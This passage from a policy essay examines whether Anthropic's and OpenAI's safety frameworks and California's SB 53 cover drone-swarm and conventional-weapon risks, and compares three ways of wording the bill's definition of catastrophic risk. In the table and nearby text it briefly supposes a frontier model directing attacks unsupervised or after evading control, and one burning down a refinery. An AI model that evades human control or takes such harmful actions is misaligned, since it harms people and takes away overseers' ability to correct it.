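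Ordinary customers face much stricter rules. Anthropic's usage policy forbids them to develop, design or test weapons of any kind. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit weapons development, procurement or use, "including conventional weapons or CBRNE". Both companies' rules therefore cover more kinds of weapons than their frameworks do. California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires developers to publish any general restrictions on the use of a new frontier model, but it does not require them to test how much the model would help someone who broke the rule on conventional weapons.

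### A danger named but not tracked

Anthropic looks inconsistent when it warns the public about drone armies but leaves them out of its safety framework. It can reply that the framework mostly determines what safeguards a model needs, and that safeguards against anonymous customers would not stop a government that is itself the customer. Contracts and legislation are better suited to that danger. Anthropic's policy does touch on the subject, since it mentions weapons development as a field of research.

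This reply is mostly convincing for swarms controlled by governments. Anthropic lost a major customer by insisting on its restriction, which is better evidence that it takes the danger seriously than a line in a framework would be. But the Pentagon can now buy from companies with weaker restrictions, and no contract binds a government that has stolen a model. Amodei's remedy was oversight by other branches of government, which neither contracts nor frameworks can provide.

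The reply is weaker for private customers. Both companies forbid them to work on conventional weapons, but neither framework requires a test of how much a new model would help customers who did so anyway. The companies may be right that it would not help much, but without a test they are assuming this, and their models' main skill in this field, programming, is improving quickly.

### Three possible texts

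A legislature could leave the definition as it is, add conventional and autonomous weapons to the clause on expert-level assistance, or drop the list and define catastrophic risk by casualties or damage alone. The table compares these options for SB 53, assuming that the casualty threshold, the single-incident rule and the exclusions stay the same.

| Text | Swarm attacks it would cover | Swarm attacks it would miss | What else it would sweep in |
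|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional and autonomous weapons added | Those under the present wording, plus attacks where a frontier model gave expert help with the drones or their software | Attacks with small models made without such help | Expert help with guns, bombs and missiles, including for allied armies |
| Casualties or damage alone | Any to which a frontier model materially contributed | Attacks with small models made without such a contribution | Air crashes, collapsed buildings and other accidents |
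| Present wording | Attacks that a frontier model directs unsupervised or after evading control, and chemical attacks with its expert help | Coding help for drones with explosives, and small models on each drone | Nothing new |

All three would exclude lawful federal use and, in most cases, a series of attacks that each kill 20 people. They differ most on coding help and on the small vision model from *Slaughterbots*. If a frontier model had helped write or train that small model, the longer list could cover the attack, because the help would count as assistance in creating a weapon.

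The longer list would also cover much lawful warfare, because the clause on weapons, unlike the one on unsupervised conduct, does not require a crime. The exclusion for governments covers only the federal government, so if a Ukrainian company used a frontier model to design a missile that later killed 51 Russian soldiers, the model's help would count as a catastrophic risk.

Adding only autonomous weapons would avoid most of this, because the definition would cover a swarm that picks its own victims but not rifles, lorry bombs or ordinary artillery. But it would also exclude drones with human pilots, and people chose the targets in all the deadliest drone attacks where it is known how targets were chosen. The definition of autonomy would also have to be clear enough for a court to decide whether a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person hurriedly approves each target.

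Defining risk by casualties or damage alone is the simplest option and fits premise 1 best. It would cover the empty refinery that a model burns down, which SB 53 now mostly misses. But it would also cover a faulty calculation that brings down a bridge. Separating such accidents from the dangers the legislature had in mind would depend on the words "foreseeable" and "material", which are undefined. Companies would probably decide where to draw the line themselves, using something like OpenAI's five criteria. SB 1047's clause on other grave harms was a middle course.

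The present wording makes it mostly clear to developers what is on the list, and it already covers the case closest to Amodei's fear, a frontier model that commands a swarm. Its weakness is the phrase "no meaningful human oversight". The legislature could specify that neither initially ordering an attack nor confirming it without time to examine it counts as meaningful oversight.

That clarification has the strongest case for now because it does not depend on the untested claim that frontier models greatly help people build swarms. If developers measured that help and found it substantial, the case for adding autonomous weapons to the list would be much stronger.
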